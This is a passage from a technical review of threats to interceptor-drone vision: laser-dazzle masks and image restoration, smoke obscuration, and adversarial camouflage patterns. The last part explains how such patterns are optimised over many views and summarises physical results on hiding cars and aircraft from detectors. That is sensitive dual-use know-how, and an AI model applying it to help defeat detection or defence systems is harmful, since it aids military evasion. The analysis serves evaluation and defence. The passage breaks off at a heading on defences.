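| DeepRFT | 26.76 dB | 22.77 dB | 0.861 | 0.584 |
| MIMO-UNet | 24.81 dB | 24.85 dB | 0.844 | 0.651 |

SGAN-F scored highest on both measures in simulation but did worst of the three SGAN versions in the laboratory, where its image of the dazzled scene contained ghosts of the laser pattern. Peng and colleagues suspect that reflections inside the lens, which their simulation left out, caused the ghosts. The laboratory test used one scene, too few to rank the methods with confidence. But SGAN-B's PSNR was higher in the laboratory than in simulation, so the scene was probably not unusually hard, and the other networks may have relied on details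 of the simulation that a real lens does not reproduce.

### Every visible colour, on a computer

*Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) addresses two of these weaknesses with a system called NeuSee. NeuSee covers visible light from 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres, whereas the earlier work assumed a single wavelength. Its simulation also includes flare from dirt, scratches and grease on the lens.

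The system now learns the mask's shape too. One network generates the height of the mask at each point, and another restores the picture. A mask that scatters the laser more thoroughly also tends to blur the scene more, so the team first trained both networks together, then froze the mask and trained only the restoration network. The training set grew to 100,000 colour photographs, which another network expanded from three colour channels to 31 narrow bands.

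NeuSee improved restored image quality by 10.1% on average over the older half-ring mask, measured by absolute error per pixel. The new mask's advantage in suppressing the laser is unclear because the paper reports it as 5 times in the text and 100 times in a figure caption. All the results come from simulation, with lasers up to a million times the saturation level, so nobody has shown that adding flare to the training removes the ghosts that a real lens produced in 2024.

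### A plastic plate and a real laser

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Wavefront coding for laser protection of electro-optical imaging systems*, tested a physical mask, a plastic plate on the front of a commercial lens, with the laser 18 to 76 m away. The mask reduced peak brightness by a factor of about 6 at the shortest distance and 30 at the longest. The factor grew with distance mostly because the ordinary camera used for comparison focused the more distant laser to a smaller and more harmful spot. The laser energy needed to damage the sensor rose by similar factors, about 5 to 33.

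Thirty is far below the half-ring mask's thousand, but the plate that achieves it can screw onto a lens. Liu and colleagues also adapted their restoration network, NAFNet, with 800 pairs of real pictures rather than simulation alone. On 266 test images, the average PSNR was 24.5 dB without the laser and 24.3 dB with it. The laser spot still saturated, and the scene behind it was lost.

A group at the Fraunhofer institute in Germany defocuses the image to spread the laser light. Henrichsen, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a sensor hardened against laser damage independent of wavelength*, placed the sensor behind the focal plane, where the laser spot is wider. This leaves room at the focus for a limiter, a material that becomes less transparent under intense light. A patterned aperture makes the blur easier to reverse, and *Laser Protection via Jointly Learned Defocus and Image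 Reconstruction* (2025) optimises that pattern. Dippon, Limbach and colleagues describe a system in which a second camera records the true scene, so that the reconstruction network can learn the flaws of the system's own optics.

All these designs blur the picture on every flight, including the many where nobody shines a laser. If the restoration software fails, a pilot has only the blurred video.

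### What happens to nine pixels

Neither of Peng's papers ran a detector or tracker on the restored images, and the quality scores are a poor substitute. For example, a distant drone might cover 27 pixels of a 512 by 512 image and differ from the sky by half the brightness range. If the network replaced the drone with perfectly smooth sky, the interceptor would lose its target, but the PSNR of an image at Liu's level would fall by only about 0.03 dB.

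Blur makes such a target difficult to recover even without a laser. If the drone covers 18 pixels, each 3,000 electrons darker than a sky of 6,000, and the mask spreads this shadow evenly over 900 pixels, each pixel is only 60 electrons darker, which is less than its own noise of about 77. The 900 pixels together still contain the drone's signal, and deconvolution in effect adds them up, but the signal-to-noise ratio is about seven times lower than without a mask.

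A lamp on the target drone is the worst case, because the lamp's pattern lies almost exactly over the drone's and saturates the pixels that hold most of the information about the drone.

The network's output for those pixels is only a guess. A GAN is trained to produce pictures that look real, and one trained on general photographs may well produce empty sky in place of a small drone. It could also sharpen a leftover ghost into something that a detector classifies as a target. The false target would be the worse error, because the tracking filter would follow it.

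A designer could reduce this risk by giving the tracker a map of the filled-in pixels along with the picture, so that it treats those pixels as missing. Keeping the raw image would also make sense, because home-on-jam needs the glare that the network removes.

### Fifty milliseconds

SGAN restores 25 images of 256 by 256 pixels per second, or one every 40 milliseconds. This is slightly slower than an ordinary 30-frame-per-second camera and a quarter of the rate of the thermal camera in Brussels. At this resolution and with a 20-degree field of view, a Shahed at 500 m is less than 4 pixels wide instead of 9. NAFNet takes 50 milliseconds to restore an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

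The delay alone would do little harm. In 50 milliseconds, a target that starts to swerve at 5 m/s² moves less than a centimetre from its predicted position. An interceptor turning at 100 degrees per second rotates 5 degrees in that time, but software can correct for this if it stores the gyroscope readings from the moment of exposure.

Computing power is the harder problem. Liu and colleagues ran NAFNet on a powerful desktop graphics card, while an interceptor's small computer also has to run the detector. If restoration took ten times as long on board, the interceptor would get two frames per second, or about 32 during the chase from 500 m to 50 m described earlier and 6 in a head-on approach. Liu's full sensor has 24 times as many pixels as the test images, so even the desktop card would need over a second per frame if processing time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Restoring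 only a window around the target's predicted position would help during tracking, but not during the search.

The camera in the 2024 laboratory test also used an exposure of a tenth of a second, which limits it to ten frames per second. If the line of sight rotates one degree per second, the target smears across about 3 pixels of the example camera during an exposure that long. Peng and colleagues list motion blur among the conditions they still have to examine.

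## Smoke and other obscurants

An obscurant is a cloud of airborne particles, such as smoke or fog, that absorbs or scatters light on its way from a target to a sensor. Smoke removes the light that forms the picture, so the filters and shorter exposures that can reduce the unwanted light from laser dazzle don't help. Smoke's effect depends strongly on wavelength, and a cloud that hides a drone from a daylight camera may only slightly dim it in a thermal one.

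### How a cloud dims the picture

A particle can absorb light, which warms the particle, or scatter it in a new direction. Either way, the light does not reach the pixel it was heading for. Each thin slice of an even cloud removes the same fraction of the light that enters it, so the light falls exponentially with depth:

T = exp(−τ)

T is the transmission, the share of light that passes straight through. The optical depth τ is the cloud's thickness multiplied by its extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly each metre of cloud absorbs and scatters light. At an optical depth of 1, 37% of the light passes straight through, falling to about 5% at an optical depth of 3.

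The same cloud has a different optical depth in each band. Smoke particles are mostly smaller than a micrometre, and particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter weakly. *SmokeSeer* (2025), which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from smoky images, treats scattering by smoke as negligible in the long-wave band. If a cloud has an optical depth of 3 in visible light and 0.3 in a thermal band, about 74% of the thermal radiation passes through it. If the cloud is twice as thick, 55% of the thermal radiation passes but only 0.25% of the visible light. The tenfold difference is only an illustration, since armies also have smokes designed to block infrared.

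A thermal camera that works well in smoke may fail in fog or cloud, because fog droplets are often 10 micrometres across or more, which is comparable to the wavelengths that a long-wave camera records.

### The light that the cloud adds

Smoke also scatters sunlight into the camera's lens by day and, in thermal bands, emits radiation that depends on its temperature. This extra light covers both target and background and reduces the contrast between them.

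Contrast is the difference in brightness between target and background, divided by the brightness of the background. If the background has brightness B and the cloud adds brightness A, the share of the original contrast that remains is

remaining contrast = T / (T + A/B)

*Evaluation of interference effects of smokescreen on IR imaging* (Han and Zhang, 2018) derives an equivalent formula for thermal cameras, with extra terms for the air.

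In the camera example used earlier, a sky pixel collects 6,000 electrons and a drone pixel 3,000. Smoke with a transmission of 5% cuts these to 300 and 150. If the smoke adds no light, the drone is still half as bright as the sky, and the difference is nearly nine times the noise. If scattered sunlight adds 5,700 electrons to each pixel, the values become 6,000 and 5,850, so only a twentieth of the contrast remains and the difference is less than twice the noise. Software can subtract the scattered light if it is even and stretch the remaining contrast, but it can't remove the random noise that the light adds.

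In this example, contrast and transmission fall by the same factor. If stronger sunlight made the smoky sky twice as bright as the clear one, 2.5% of the original contrast would remain, although transmission would still be 5%. Contrast falls further than transmission whenever the cloud brightens the background.

Fire researchers have measured how much surrounding light reduces visibility through smoke. In *Reappraisal of Jin's visibility through fire smoke experiment*, Cheung, Bielawski and colleagues repeated and extended Japanese experiments from the 1970s on illuminated exit signs. An observer looked at a glowing shape through 5.5 m of white smoke. At the same brightness, the shape stayed visible up to an extinction coefficient of about 1.5 per metre in near darkness (1 lux), but only up to 0.9 in a lit chamber (222 lux). These correspond to optical depths of about 8 and 5, so in near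 darkness the observer could still see the shape with about 1/27 as much of its light getting through.

The observer knew the sign's shape and position in advance, whereas an interceptor's detector lacks this information about its target. Still, the physics suggests that smoke hides a drone carrying a lamp less well at night than by day.

### A person in front of a thermal camera

Han and Zhang also tested a handheld long-wave imager. They placed a person on the far side of a smoke-filled box and took a picture every 5 seconds. The smoke completely blocked a red laser within 6 seconds, but more than 40% of the long-wave radiation still passed through it at the end of the test.

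The imager lost the person after 60 seconds, even though the long-wave transmission was still 55%. By then the contrast in the picture had dropped to 2.33% of its original value. Han and Zhang had calculated, from the imager's sensitivity and assumed values for the person and the background, that recognition would fail below 3.36%, and they take the result as support for their theory.

The agreement is looser than these figures suggest. The previous picture, taken 5 seconds earlier, kept 19% of the contrast and showed a fairly complete outline of the person, so the true limit could be anywhere between 19% and 2.33%. For the measured transmission and smoke temperature, their formula also gives about a third of the contrast remaining, even if the smoke radiates as strongly as a solid black surface. The imager's processing may explain part of the gap. Its clear picture had a contrast of 0.88,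 compared with 0.23 calculated for the scene, so it had probably stretched the contrast before anyone measured it. A transmission of 55% is therefore not a general limit for thermal cameras.

The target was also unusually hard to detect because the person (32.2 °C) and the smoke (29.5 °C) radiated almost equally. The exhaust of a jet-powered Geran is hundreds of degrees hotter than its surroundings and would still stand out through smoke with the same transmission.

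### A burning tyre in a tunnel

The most detailed comparison of sensors in real fire smoke is *Multi-Sensor Visibility Study based on a Hot Smoke Experiment in a Tunnel* (Ladstaedter, Schraml and Studnicka, 2023), carried out in a test tunnel in Austria. The team burned a car tyre with fuel and pointed a video camera, a long-wave thermal camera, a lidar and a radar at ten boards 15 to 66 m away. The boards carried printed black-and-white patterns for the video camera, and every other board also had a small disc heated to about 40 °C for the thermal camera.

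The table shows the contrast of both kinds of target at one moment of heavy smoke. The team set the visibility limit at 5 on this scale.

| Distance | Printed pattern, video camera | Heated disc, thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 19.3 | 39.6 |
| 26 m | 4.8 | 30.2 |
| 37 m | 1.9 | 23.7 |
| 49 m | 0.7 | 22.4 |
| 60 m | 1.0 | 19.0 |

The pattern was barely visible on the video camera at 26 m, while the thermal camera still showed the disc with plenty of contrast at 60 m. In the first of the two tests, the thermal camera also showed a firefighter about 37 m away who was invisible in the video.

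The discs were easy targets, however. The tunnel was far cooler than 40 °C, and everything above a temperature well below that appeared white in the converted thermal images, so smoke could dim a disc somewhat before its measured contrast changed. The boards were almost invisible to the thermal camera before there was any smoke, because they were at the same temperature as the tunnel. They became visible once the fire had warmed them.

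Hot smoke and flames occasionally blinded the thermal camera briefly when they passed directly in front of it. *SmokeSeer* describes the same limitation, noting that smoke can glow in the image near the fire, although it is largely transparent to long-wave cameras once it has cooled.

The lidar did little better than the video camera. In the first test, the lidar's range fell from 66 m to less than 15 m in about three minutes as the smoke thickened. Its light has to cross the smoke twice, so if 5% gets through each way, only 0.25% is left after the round trip.

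Ladstaedter and colleagues saw no obvious effect of the smoke on the radar, which kept showing the five boards within its 40 m range and firefighters who were practically invisible in the video. But they could not operate the radar when the smoke was thickest, and they did not analyse the strength of its signal. They measured smoke by the number of boards visible in the camera images, so their results can't be converted into an optical depth.

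### When a guidance system lost its target

Neither the smoke box nor the tunnel involved a tracker. The nearest thing to a seeker test is a field experiment by the Chemical Defense Institute, a Chinese military laboratory. In *Experimental study on evaluation of smoke interference effectiveness based on image quality*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared smoky pictures with clear ones using normalized correlation and structural similarity (SSIM), both explained in earlier sections. An infrared guidance system lost its target when the correlation fell below 0.4 or the SSIM below 0.72.

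Linking a picture score to an actual loss of the target improves on Zheng's laser experiments, in which researchers chose the pass mark partly by eye. The limits probably depend on the guidance system. The smoke often failed to mask the target. The abstract puts the probability of effective masking at 0.50 for one type of smoke munition and 0.66 for another, but doesn't explain whether this means a share of the time or a share of the trials. It also omits the smoke's transmission and the number of trials.

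SSIM may also be a poor way to set such a limit. In a related field study, *A method for evaluating the effectiveness of smokescreen jamming*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined edge directions, brightness and deep-network features into a new index. They report that it was 26% more accurate than SSIM and 533% more accurate than PSNR, the measure of pixel error used to judge camera repairs. If accuracy here means the percentage of correct assessments, PSNR was right less than a sixth of the time. The new index improved on the team's earlier one by only about 3%.

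### Simulated weather and learned detectors

Testing a neural-network detector in smoke requires pictures with known target positions and, ideally, a clear version of each scene. *SmokeBench* (Jin, Chen and Yang, 2025) describes a lack of large real-world datasets of this kind and provides aligned pairs of smoky and clear surveillance pictures at several smoke concentrations. The pairs are used to train and compare software that removes smoke from images. They show the early stages of fires, so they are of little use for judging how well a detector would spot a drone against the sky.

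Many researchers simulate bad visibility. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) trained detectors on "thermal" pictures made by recolouring ordinary photographs, and on pictures with simulated fog and blur. Recolouring adds no information about temperature, so a vehicle hidden by smoke in the original photograph stays hidden in the recoloured version, whereas a real thermal camera might still detect it.

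Artificial rain offers an indirect comparison for drone detectors. In *Investigation of UAV Detection in Images with Complex Backgrounds and Rainy Artifacts*, Munir, Siddiqui and Anwar (2024) trained four detectors on clear pictures of drones and birds, then drew rain streaks onto 2,528 test pictures at three strengths. They scored the detectors by mAP50, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of targets found. A detection is correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half.

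| Detector | No rain | Drizzle | Heavy rain | Torrential rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 95.6% | 66.8% | 65.1% | 47.2% |
| YOLOv8m | 91.3% | 65.7% | 60.2% | 42.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.5% | 50.4% | 45.3% | 37.4% |
| RetinaNet | 82.5% | 46.3% | 43.7% | 35.6% |

All four detectors lost more than half their score in torrential rain. (The paper's text gives these losses in percentage points, but its figures are relative.) Much of the loss appeared in the lightest rain. YOLOv5m lost 29 points in drizzle and less than 2 more in heavy rain, which suggests that the unfamiliar look of the streaks lowered its score more than the light they blocked. Training on rainy pictures might recover some of this loss, but Munir and colleagues left them out of the training data to test the detectors in unexpected conditions.

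Smoke weakens the real edges in an image, whereas rain streaks add sharp false ones, so a detector trained to ignore streaks might still fail in smoke. The percentages in the table are therefore not an estimate for smoke.

Recordings made in measured weather are a better basis for comparison than effects added to images. Mehra (2025), in *Would SWIR modality help for detection and segmentation*, used a visible camera and two short-wave infrared cameras, which record wavelengths between the near-infrared and thermal bands, at different rainfall rates and fog visibilities, and applied networks trained on visible images directly to the infrared ones. The study is about roads, and none of these works tests a learned drone detector in real smoke.

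### A cloud that stays and a drone that leaves

A building or parked vehicle needs a steady supply of smoke to stay covered, because a 5 m/s wind would carry a cloud 100 m long clear of it in 20 seconds. A critic of the US Army's current smoke equipment, quoted in Army Times' *the army is working to produce a next gen battlefield smokescreen* (2025), recalls that an older vehicle-mounted system could screen for 90 minutes against visible observation but only 30 against infrared.

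The US military has also tested smoke against attack from above. *Army Engineers Provide Obscurant Expertise to Marine Corps* (Coleman, 2022) describes a project to find a light, cheap way to protect a vehicle. According to a photo caption from the test (Wychock, 2022), grenades fired from the vehicle created a screen overhead, and instruments measured how well it blocked visible and infrared observation. These measurements don't establish whether the screen would protect the vehicle, because a weapon that already has the vehicle's position may not need to see it.

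Smoke over a site can also hinder the defenders. An attack drone that flies to stored coordinates does not need a view of its target, but the interceptor sent to stop it may need a clear view of the drone.

Smoke gives a flying drone much less protection because the drone leaves the cloud behind. At 200 km/h it crosses 100 m of smoke in under two seconds. If an interceptor approaches from ahead, the drone emerges on the interceptor's side of the cloud, in plain view.

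The cloud blocks the interceptor's view for longer when the interceptor comes from behind. Suppose the interceptor is flying at 300 km/h, 200 m behind the drone, when a small opaque cloud forms at the drone's position. The interceptor reaches the cloud after 2.4 seconds, by which time the drone is 133 m ahead. If the drone has accelerated sideways at 5 m/s² throughout, it is 14 m from its predicted position, or about 6 degrees to one side. The drone is still within the example camera's 20-degree view, and the interceptor has nearly five seconds left to correct its course. A continuous trail could block the view for longer, but the drone would have to carry enough smoke to sustain it, and the trail would show the drone's path.

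These are calculations for an idealised cloud. None of the experiments above used an interceptor, and there is no known public test of one homing through smoke.

### Tracking through the gap

When smoke hides the target, the tracking filter keeps predicting its position, as it does after any missed detection, but the search area grows quickly. If the target swerves at 5 m/s², as in the earlier example, its image in the example camera 200 m away is about 23 pixels from the predicted point after one second and 92 pixels after two. Because the target could have turned in any direction, doubling the time without a detection makes the search area sixteen times larger, and more birds, cloud edges and other false candidates can fall inside it. After four seconds, when van Hamersveld's team gave up on a target, the error could be 40 m.

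Smoke can also disrupt tracking before the target disappears. Some trackers update their reference picture of the target in every frame to follow changes in its size and angle. If the target fades gradually, such a tracker may absorb smoke into its reference picture and end up following the cloud. It would then register no gap in tracking, and its steering filter would use the cloud's position as a valid measurement. A tracker can reduce this risk by freezing its reference picture when the match gets worse, but it then follows a turning target less well.

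Real smoke is uneven, which helps the interceptor. A brief glimpse of the target through a thin patch resets the tracking error and shrinks the search area, if the detector recognises the target in one or two frames.

### Adding a thermal camera or radar

A thermal camera can often avoid the gap, at least in cooled smoke. It fails if the smoke is hot, if the cloud also blocks the thermal band, or if the target matches the temperature of its background. It can also produce false targets. *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022) reports that small sunlit clouds and the sunlit edges of large ones commonly caused false alarms from its thermal camera. A sunlit patch of smoke might have the same effect.

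An interceptor with both visible and thermal cameras needs a way to determine which is more reliable. *TriNetra* (2026), a surveillance system that detects people and vehicles, calculates a reliability score for each thermal image from its contrast, sharpness, saturation, alignment with the visible image and the information the two share. The score controls how much the thermal image contributes to detection.

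With deliberately corrupted thermal pictures, this system reached an mAP50 of 43.6%. The figure was 38.4% when the thermal picture was given a fixed weight, 29.2% when it was used in full and 25.0% when it was ignored, so even a damaged thermal picture was better than none in this test. The test did not use smoke, which would more often spoil the visible picture and leave the thermal one usable, so an interceptor would need a similar score for both cameras.

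Radar is even less sensitive to smoke. The radar in the Austrian tunnel used a wavelength of about 4 mm, thousands of times the size of a typical smoke particle. Radar also measures distance and closing speed directly. But a small drone reflects little of the signal, ground echoes can hide a low-flying drone, and a radio jammer can disrupt radar even in clear air.

A small radar also measures direction coarsely. At a wavelength of 4 mm, an antenna 10 cm wide produces a beam a little over 2 degrees across, which covers about 4 m at a distance of 100 m. One pixel of the example camera covers 5.5 cm at that distance. Processing can locate the centre of a strong echo more finely than the beam width, but an interceptor that has to collide with its target would still benefit from a camera for the last part of the flight. Radar is better suited to keeping the search area small until the camera finds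 the target again.

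## Patterns that hide aircraft and vehicles from detectors

Unlike smoke or glare, an adversarial pattern leaves the target in plain view, often in bright colours. It disturbs the edges, colours and textures that a neural network has learned to associate with an aircraft, and it can do this without hiding the outline from a person. Ordinary camouflage makes an object look like its surroundings. A grey drone against a grey sky is hard for both pilots and neural networks to see because there is little contrast, whereas an adversarial pattern may well increase the contrast.

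*Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) notes that the patches researchers had adapted to drone imagery were easy for people to notice. Such a pattern could therefore make a drone easier to spot for pilots who hunt it by video. Against detection software, however, a computed pattern can work better than camouflage paint. *TACO* (2024) tested three textures on a simulated truck: a common military camouflage, random pixels, and a pattern computed against the fast detector YOLOv8. The detection rate was much lower with the computed pattern than with the other two.

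Most experiments test patterns on cars and parked aircraft, because overhead images of them are plentiful. None of the experiments described here put a pattern on a drone in flight.

### One pattern for many views

A pattern computed for a single photograph is of little use, because the next photograph shows the object from another angle or in another light. Designers therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation. In simplified form, the program searches for the pattern P that minimises

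average over all views v of S(v, P) + penalty(P)

S is the detector's highest confidence score when the pattern appears in view v. The penalty grows if the pattern contains colours a printer can't reproduce or changes too abruptly from one point to the next.

The program starts with a pattern of random colours and pastes it onto the object in many training pictures, each time with a slightly different size, rotation, brightness and contrast. It runs the detector on these pictures, calculates which small change to each point of the pattern would lower the detector's score, and makes those changes. It then repeats the process without changing the detector.

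Averaging over views makes a pattern more robust, but weaker in any one view than a pattern made for that view alone. Suppose pattern A lowers the detector's score to 0.1 in one view out of ten and leaves it at 0.9 in the other nine, while pattern B lowers it to 0.5 in all ten. The averages are 0.82 and 0.5, so the program selects B, even though A's lowest score is lower than B's. If the detector reports only objects that score at least 0.6, B hides the object in every view and A in just one.

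A pattern looks different to a real camera than it does in simulation. Printing shifts its colours, and sunlight, shade and the camera's processing shift them further. Viewing it at an angle compresses it in one direction. At a distance, neighbouring elements blend, so a pixel that covers both a black square and a white square records grey.

Designers can simulate these effects, but the realism of the simulated views largely limits how well a pattern can work, according to earlier research cited in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026). That paper's own pattern still weakened in side views, though more gradually than the patterns it was compared with. *VFACamou* (2026), which deals with people seen from drones, says flat patterns fail when the viewpoint changes. For vehicles seen from above, *Texture- and Shape-based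 Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) found that unconstrained textures were highly effective, but textures constrained to be easier to apply worked less well.

### Aircraft in overhead pictures

A parked aircraft is too big to cover quickly with a net, and its outline may still show through. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tried a small patch instead in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*. They reasoned that analysts increasingly let software choose which images to look at, so an analyst may never see an aircraft that the software misses.

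The Dutch team computed patches against YOLOv2, an early fast detector, and inserted them digitally into about 850 test pictures from satellites and Google Earth. For comparison, it also inserted random-noise patches of the same size. The table gives the detector's average precision, the same kind of score as in the artificial-rain test. The team treated the detector's findings in the unaltered pictures as the truth, so the score without a patch is 100% by definition.

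| Patch (width and height relative to the box around the aircraft) | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| 10%, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| 20%, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

Of the three patches, the 10% patch shows the pattern's effect most clearly. It covers only a hundredth of the box, and random noise of that size hardly changed the detector's score, but the computed pattern lowered it by well over half. With the larger patch, noise alone removed nearly half the score by covering part of the aircraft.

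The effect depended on bright colours. When the team adjusted the computation to produce a duller patch, which would be harder for a person or a program to spot, it lost much of its effect. Two smaller patches worked no better than one.

Nobody printed these patches, but Adhikari and colleagues expected printed ones to have a similar effect because printed patterns had already hidden people from detectors.

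### Cars from 40 and 60 metres

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) did print their patterns in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They laid a paper patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 m on the roofs of three cars, or arranged printed strips on the ground around a car. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and from a drone at 60 m. The test was white-box, against a YOLOv3 detector that they had trained to find cars from above. YOLOv3 is a later version of the Dutch team's detector.

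The table shows how much of the detector's original confidence score remained, averaged over the video frames. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Car | Pattern | Conditions | From 40 m | From 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | Roof | Sun, parked | 25.1% | 50.9% |
| Grey | Roof | Shade, parked | 25.5% | Not tested |
| Grey | Roof | Sun and shade, moving | 34.3% | Not tested |
| Grey | Strips on the ground | Sun, parked | 42.9% | Not tested |
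| White | Roof | Sun, parked | 28.5% | 74.6% |
| White | Roof | Shade, parked | 19.7% | Not tested |
| White | Roof | Sun and shade, moving | 28.6% | Not tested |
| White | Strips on the ground | Sun, parked | 74.8% | Not tested |
| Blue | Roof | Shade, parked | Not tested | 20.8% |

Unaltered cars in the paper's example pictures score above 0.9, and the team used a detection threshold of 0.5. Reducing a score of 0.9 to 28.5% of its value gives 0.26, so the detector misses the car, while reducing it to 74.6% gives 0.67, so the detector still finds it.

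Du and colleagues filmed two cars from both 40 m and 60 m. In sunlight, each car kept at least twice as much of its detection score at 60 m as at 40 m. Distance probably contributed, but the scene and camera also changed, as did the pattern, which they computed separately for each place.

Digital tests can be misleading about which pattern works better. When pasted into pictures, the strips cut the score by 81%, compared with 71% for the roof patch. On a real street in sunlight, the strips cut it by 57% for the grey car and 25% for the white one, while the roof patch cut it by 75% and 71%.

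Du and colleagues tested random patches digitally but did not print any. In the digital tests, a random roof patch cut the score by 29% in the street scene and by 51% in the car park. In the real car park, the computed patch cut the white car's score by only 25%, so this result is no evidence that the computed pattern worked better on that car than any other sheet of coloured paper would have.

### A random patch does much of the work

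Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the digital half of this design and also measured how well the detector finds cars overall. Mean average precision was 56% without patches, 20% with random roof patches and 6% with computed ones. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed patterns, but random roof patches account for 36 of the 50 points lost, which suggests that covering the roof with almost anything causes most of the drop. The computed pattern accounted for the larger part of the loss only when two strips lay beside the car.

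Their conclusion about weather also depends on how effectiveness is measured. Like Du's team, they found that adding simulated rain, fog and snow to the training views made the patterns less effective at lowering confidence scores. But the patterns trained with weather produced lower detection precision in all six of their comparisons, so a designer who cares about missed cars rather than scores might conclude that training with weather helps.

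The paper's physical results are not an independent replication of Du's. Its table cites earlier work and lists the same scores and frame counts. The abstract's range for roof patches, 0.197 to 0.343, leaves out the two weak results from 60 m.

### Patterns made for a different detector

The overhead tests so far were all white-box, and the evidence on transfer to other detectors is mixed. Du and colleagues mention earlier findings that patterns computed against YOLOv2 work poorly on its successor YOLOv3, so a software update might defeat an existing paint scheme. The *TACO* pattern fooled detectors other than its target, but to varying degrees. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports much stronger transfer. In the best cases, average precision fell by 88% in white-box tests and 85% in black-box tests.

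A simulated warplane was harder to hide. In *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024), the two best patterns lowered detection precision by 17% and 20% on average, and one built from a picture of an animal had almost no effect. According to the paper, the aircraft's surface may have distorted such pictures because its computer model had no map for wrapping an image around it.

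### Cars that a thermal camera misses

A printed colour pattern largely disappears in a thermal image, because the camera records the heat radiation the surface emits. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) points out that hot or cold materials can't directly reproduce the textures that fool visible-light detectors. A thermal pattern needs areas that differ in temperature or in emissivity, the fraction of the maximum possible heat radiation that a surface emits at its temperature. Bare metal with an emissivity of 0.1 emits an eighth as much radiation as a surface with an emissivity of 0.8 at the same temperature, and mostly reflects its surroundings.

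In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this difference to hide two real cars from a long-wave camera. They built a computer model of a car from thermal photographs, computed the shapes of five low-emissivity stickers and attached the stickers to the cars. They tested them against Faster R-CNN, a detector they had adapted to thermal street pictures.

In 3,688 pictures taken in open and underground car parks with the engines running, the detector missed 91.5% of the cars with computed stickers. It missed 6.2% with randomly cut stickers and 0.7% with none. After the engines had been off for an hour, the figures were 88.4%, 5.7% and 1.9%. This is the most convincing physical result of the group, because testing random stickers on the same cars isolated the effect of the shapes.

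Results on scale models were different. On toy cars heated with water, the detector missed 84.9% with computed stickers, but also 35.4% with random stickers and 19.1% with none. It evidently had trouble with toy cars in general, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that rely on them, such as *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), which used 1:24 models. The newest study of the visible band, *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), used a full-size Audi. It counts an attack as successful only if the detector found the car in normal paint, but its real-world test did not include a random pattern for comparison.

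In simulation, Zhu's stickers also worked on six other detectors, which missed between 73% and 96% of the cars. YOLOv3 missed 87%, but it also missed half the cars carrying random shapes and a quarter of those with no stickers, so not all of the 87% was due to the computed design.

A drone is harder to hide this way than a parked car. Low-emissivity film on a wing reflects cold sky from one side and warmer ground from the other, so its appearance would change as the drone banks. *AdvDyn* (2026) proposes a patch with adjustable emissivity because fixed thermal patterns work poorly when the scene changes. A sticker on the wing also would not hide a jet exhaust. These patterns exploit learned features, which a seeker that follows the hottest spot in the image does not use.

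### Ten centimetres at 183 metres

At 183 m, one pixel of the example camera covers 10 cm, so each element of a pattern made of 10 cm squares fills about one pixel. Farther away, several elements share a pixel and blend. An interceptor closing at 50 m/s covers the 183 m in 3.7 seconds.

The pattern may not be visible even at 183 m. The camera records alternating black and white if the squares line up with the pixels, but if they are shifted by half a pixel, each pixel receives half of a black square and half of a white one, and the row turns grey. Each square must be two pixels wide before it always fills at least one pixel completely. The squares reach that width at 92 m, with 1.8 seconds to go.

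These distances apply to a surface that faces the camera. An interceptor chasing a drone from behind sees the wings almost edge-on. From 10 degrees above the plane of the wing, a 10 cm square appears 1.7 cm deep. That depth fills one pixel at 32 m, about 0.6 seconds before impact. In Du's tests, the camera looked down on the flat roofs of cars, which is close to the best case for a pattern and unlike most interceptions.

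A detector can often find the drone before it can resolve the pattern. *Performance optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for robust drone detection* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) describes detection as unreliable for objects smaller than 8 by 8 pixels and as impaired below about 16 by 16. In the example camera, a Shahed with a wingspan of 2.5 m is 16 pixels wide at 286 m. At 50 m/s, the interceptor needs another two seconds, or about 60 frames, to get close enough for each 10 cm square of the pattern to fill one pixel.

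A longer lens doesn't change this order of events, because any camera can resolve a pattern with 25 squares across the wingspan only when the drone is at least 25 pixels wide in the image. Fewer, larger squares would be visible sooner but would give the designer less detail with which to influence the detector. On a small aircraft, an adversarial pattern is therefore more likely to interrupt a track late in the approach than to prevent the first detection.

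Even a late interruption can cause a miss. If the pattern hid the drone completely from 92 m onwards and the drone swerved at 5 m/s², it would end up about 8 m from its predicted position, outside the 3 m that van Hamersveld's team counted as an interception. But the pattern would have to keep working as the drone's image grew from 50 pixels wide to wider than the whole picture.

The physical tests offer little guidance on an interceptor's approach. Zhu's team simulated distances of 1 to 8 m. At 8 m, a car 4.4 m long looks as large as a Shahed does at 4.5 m. An interceptor flying at 50 m/s is that close less than a tenth of a second before impact. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) placed the camera 5 or 10 cm from 1:12 model cars, equivalent to 0.6 or 1.2 m from a full-size car.

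### What defences can do, and what they cost

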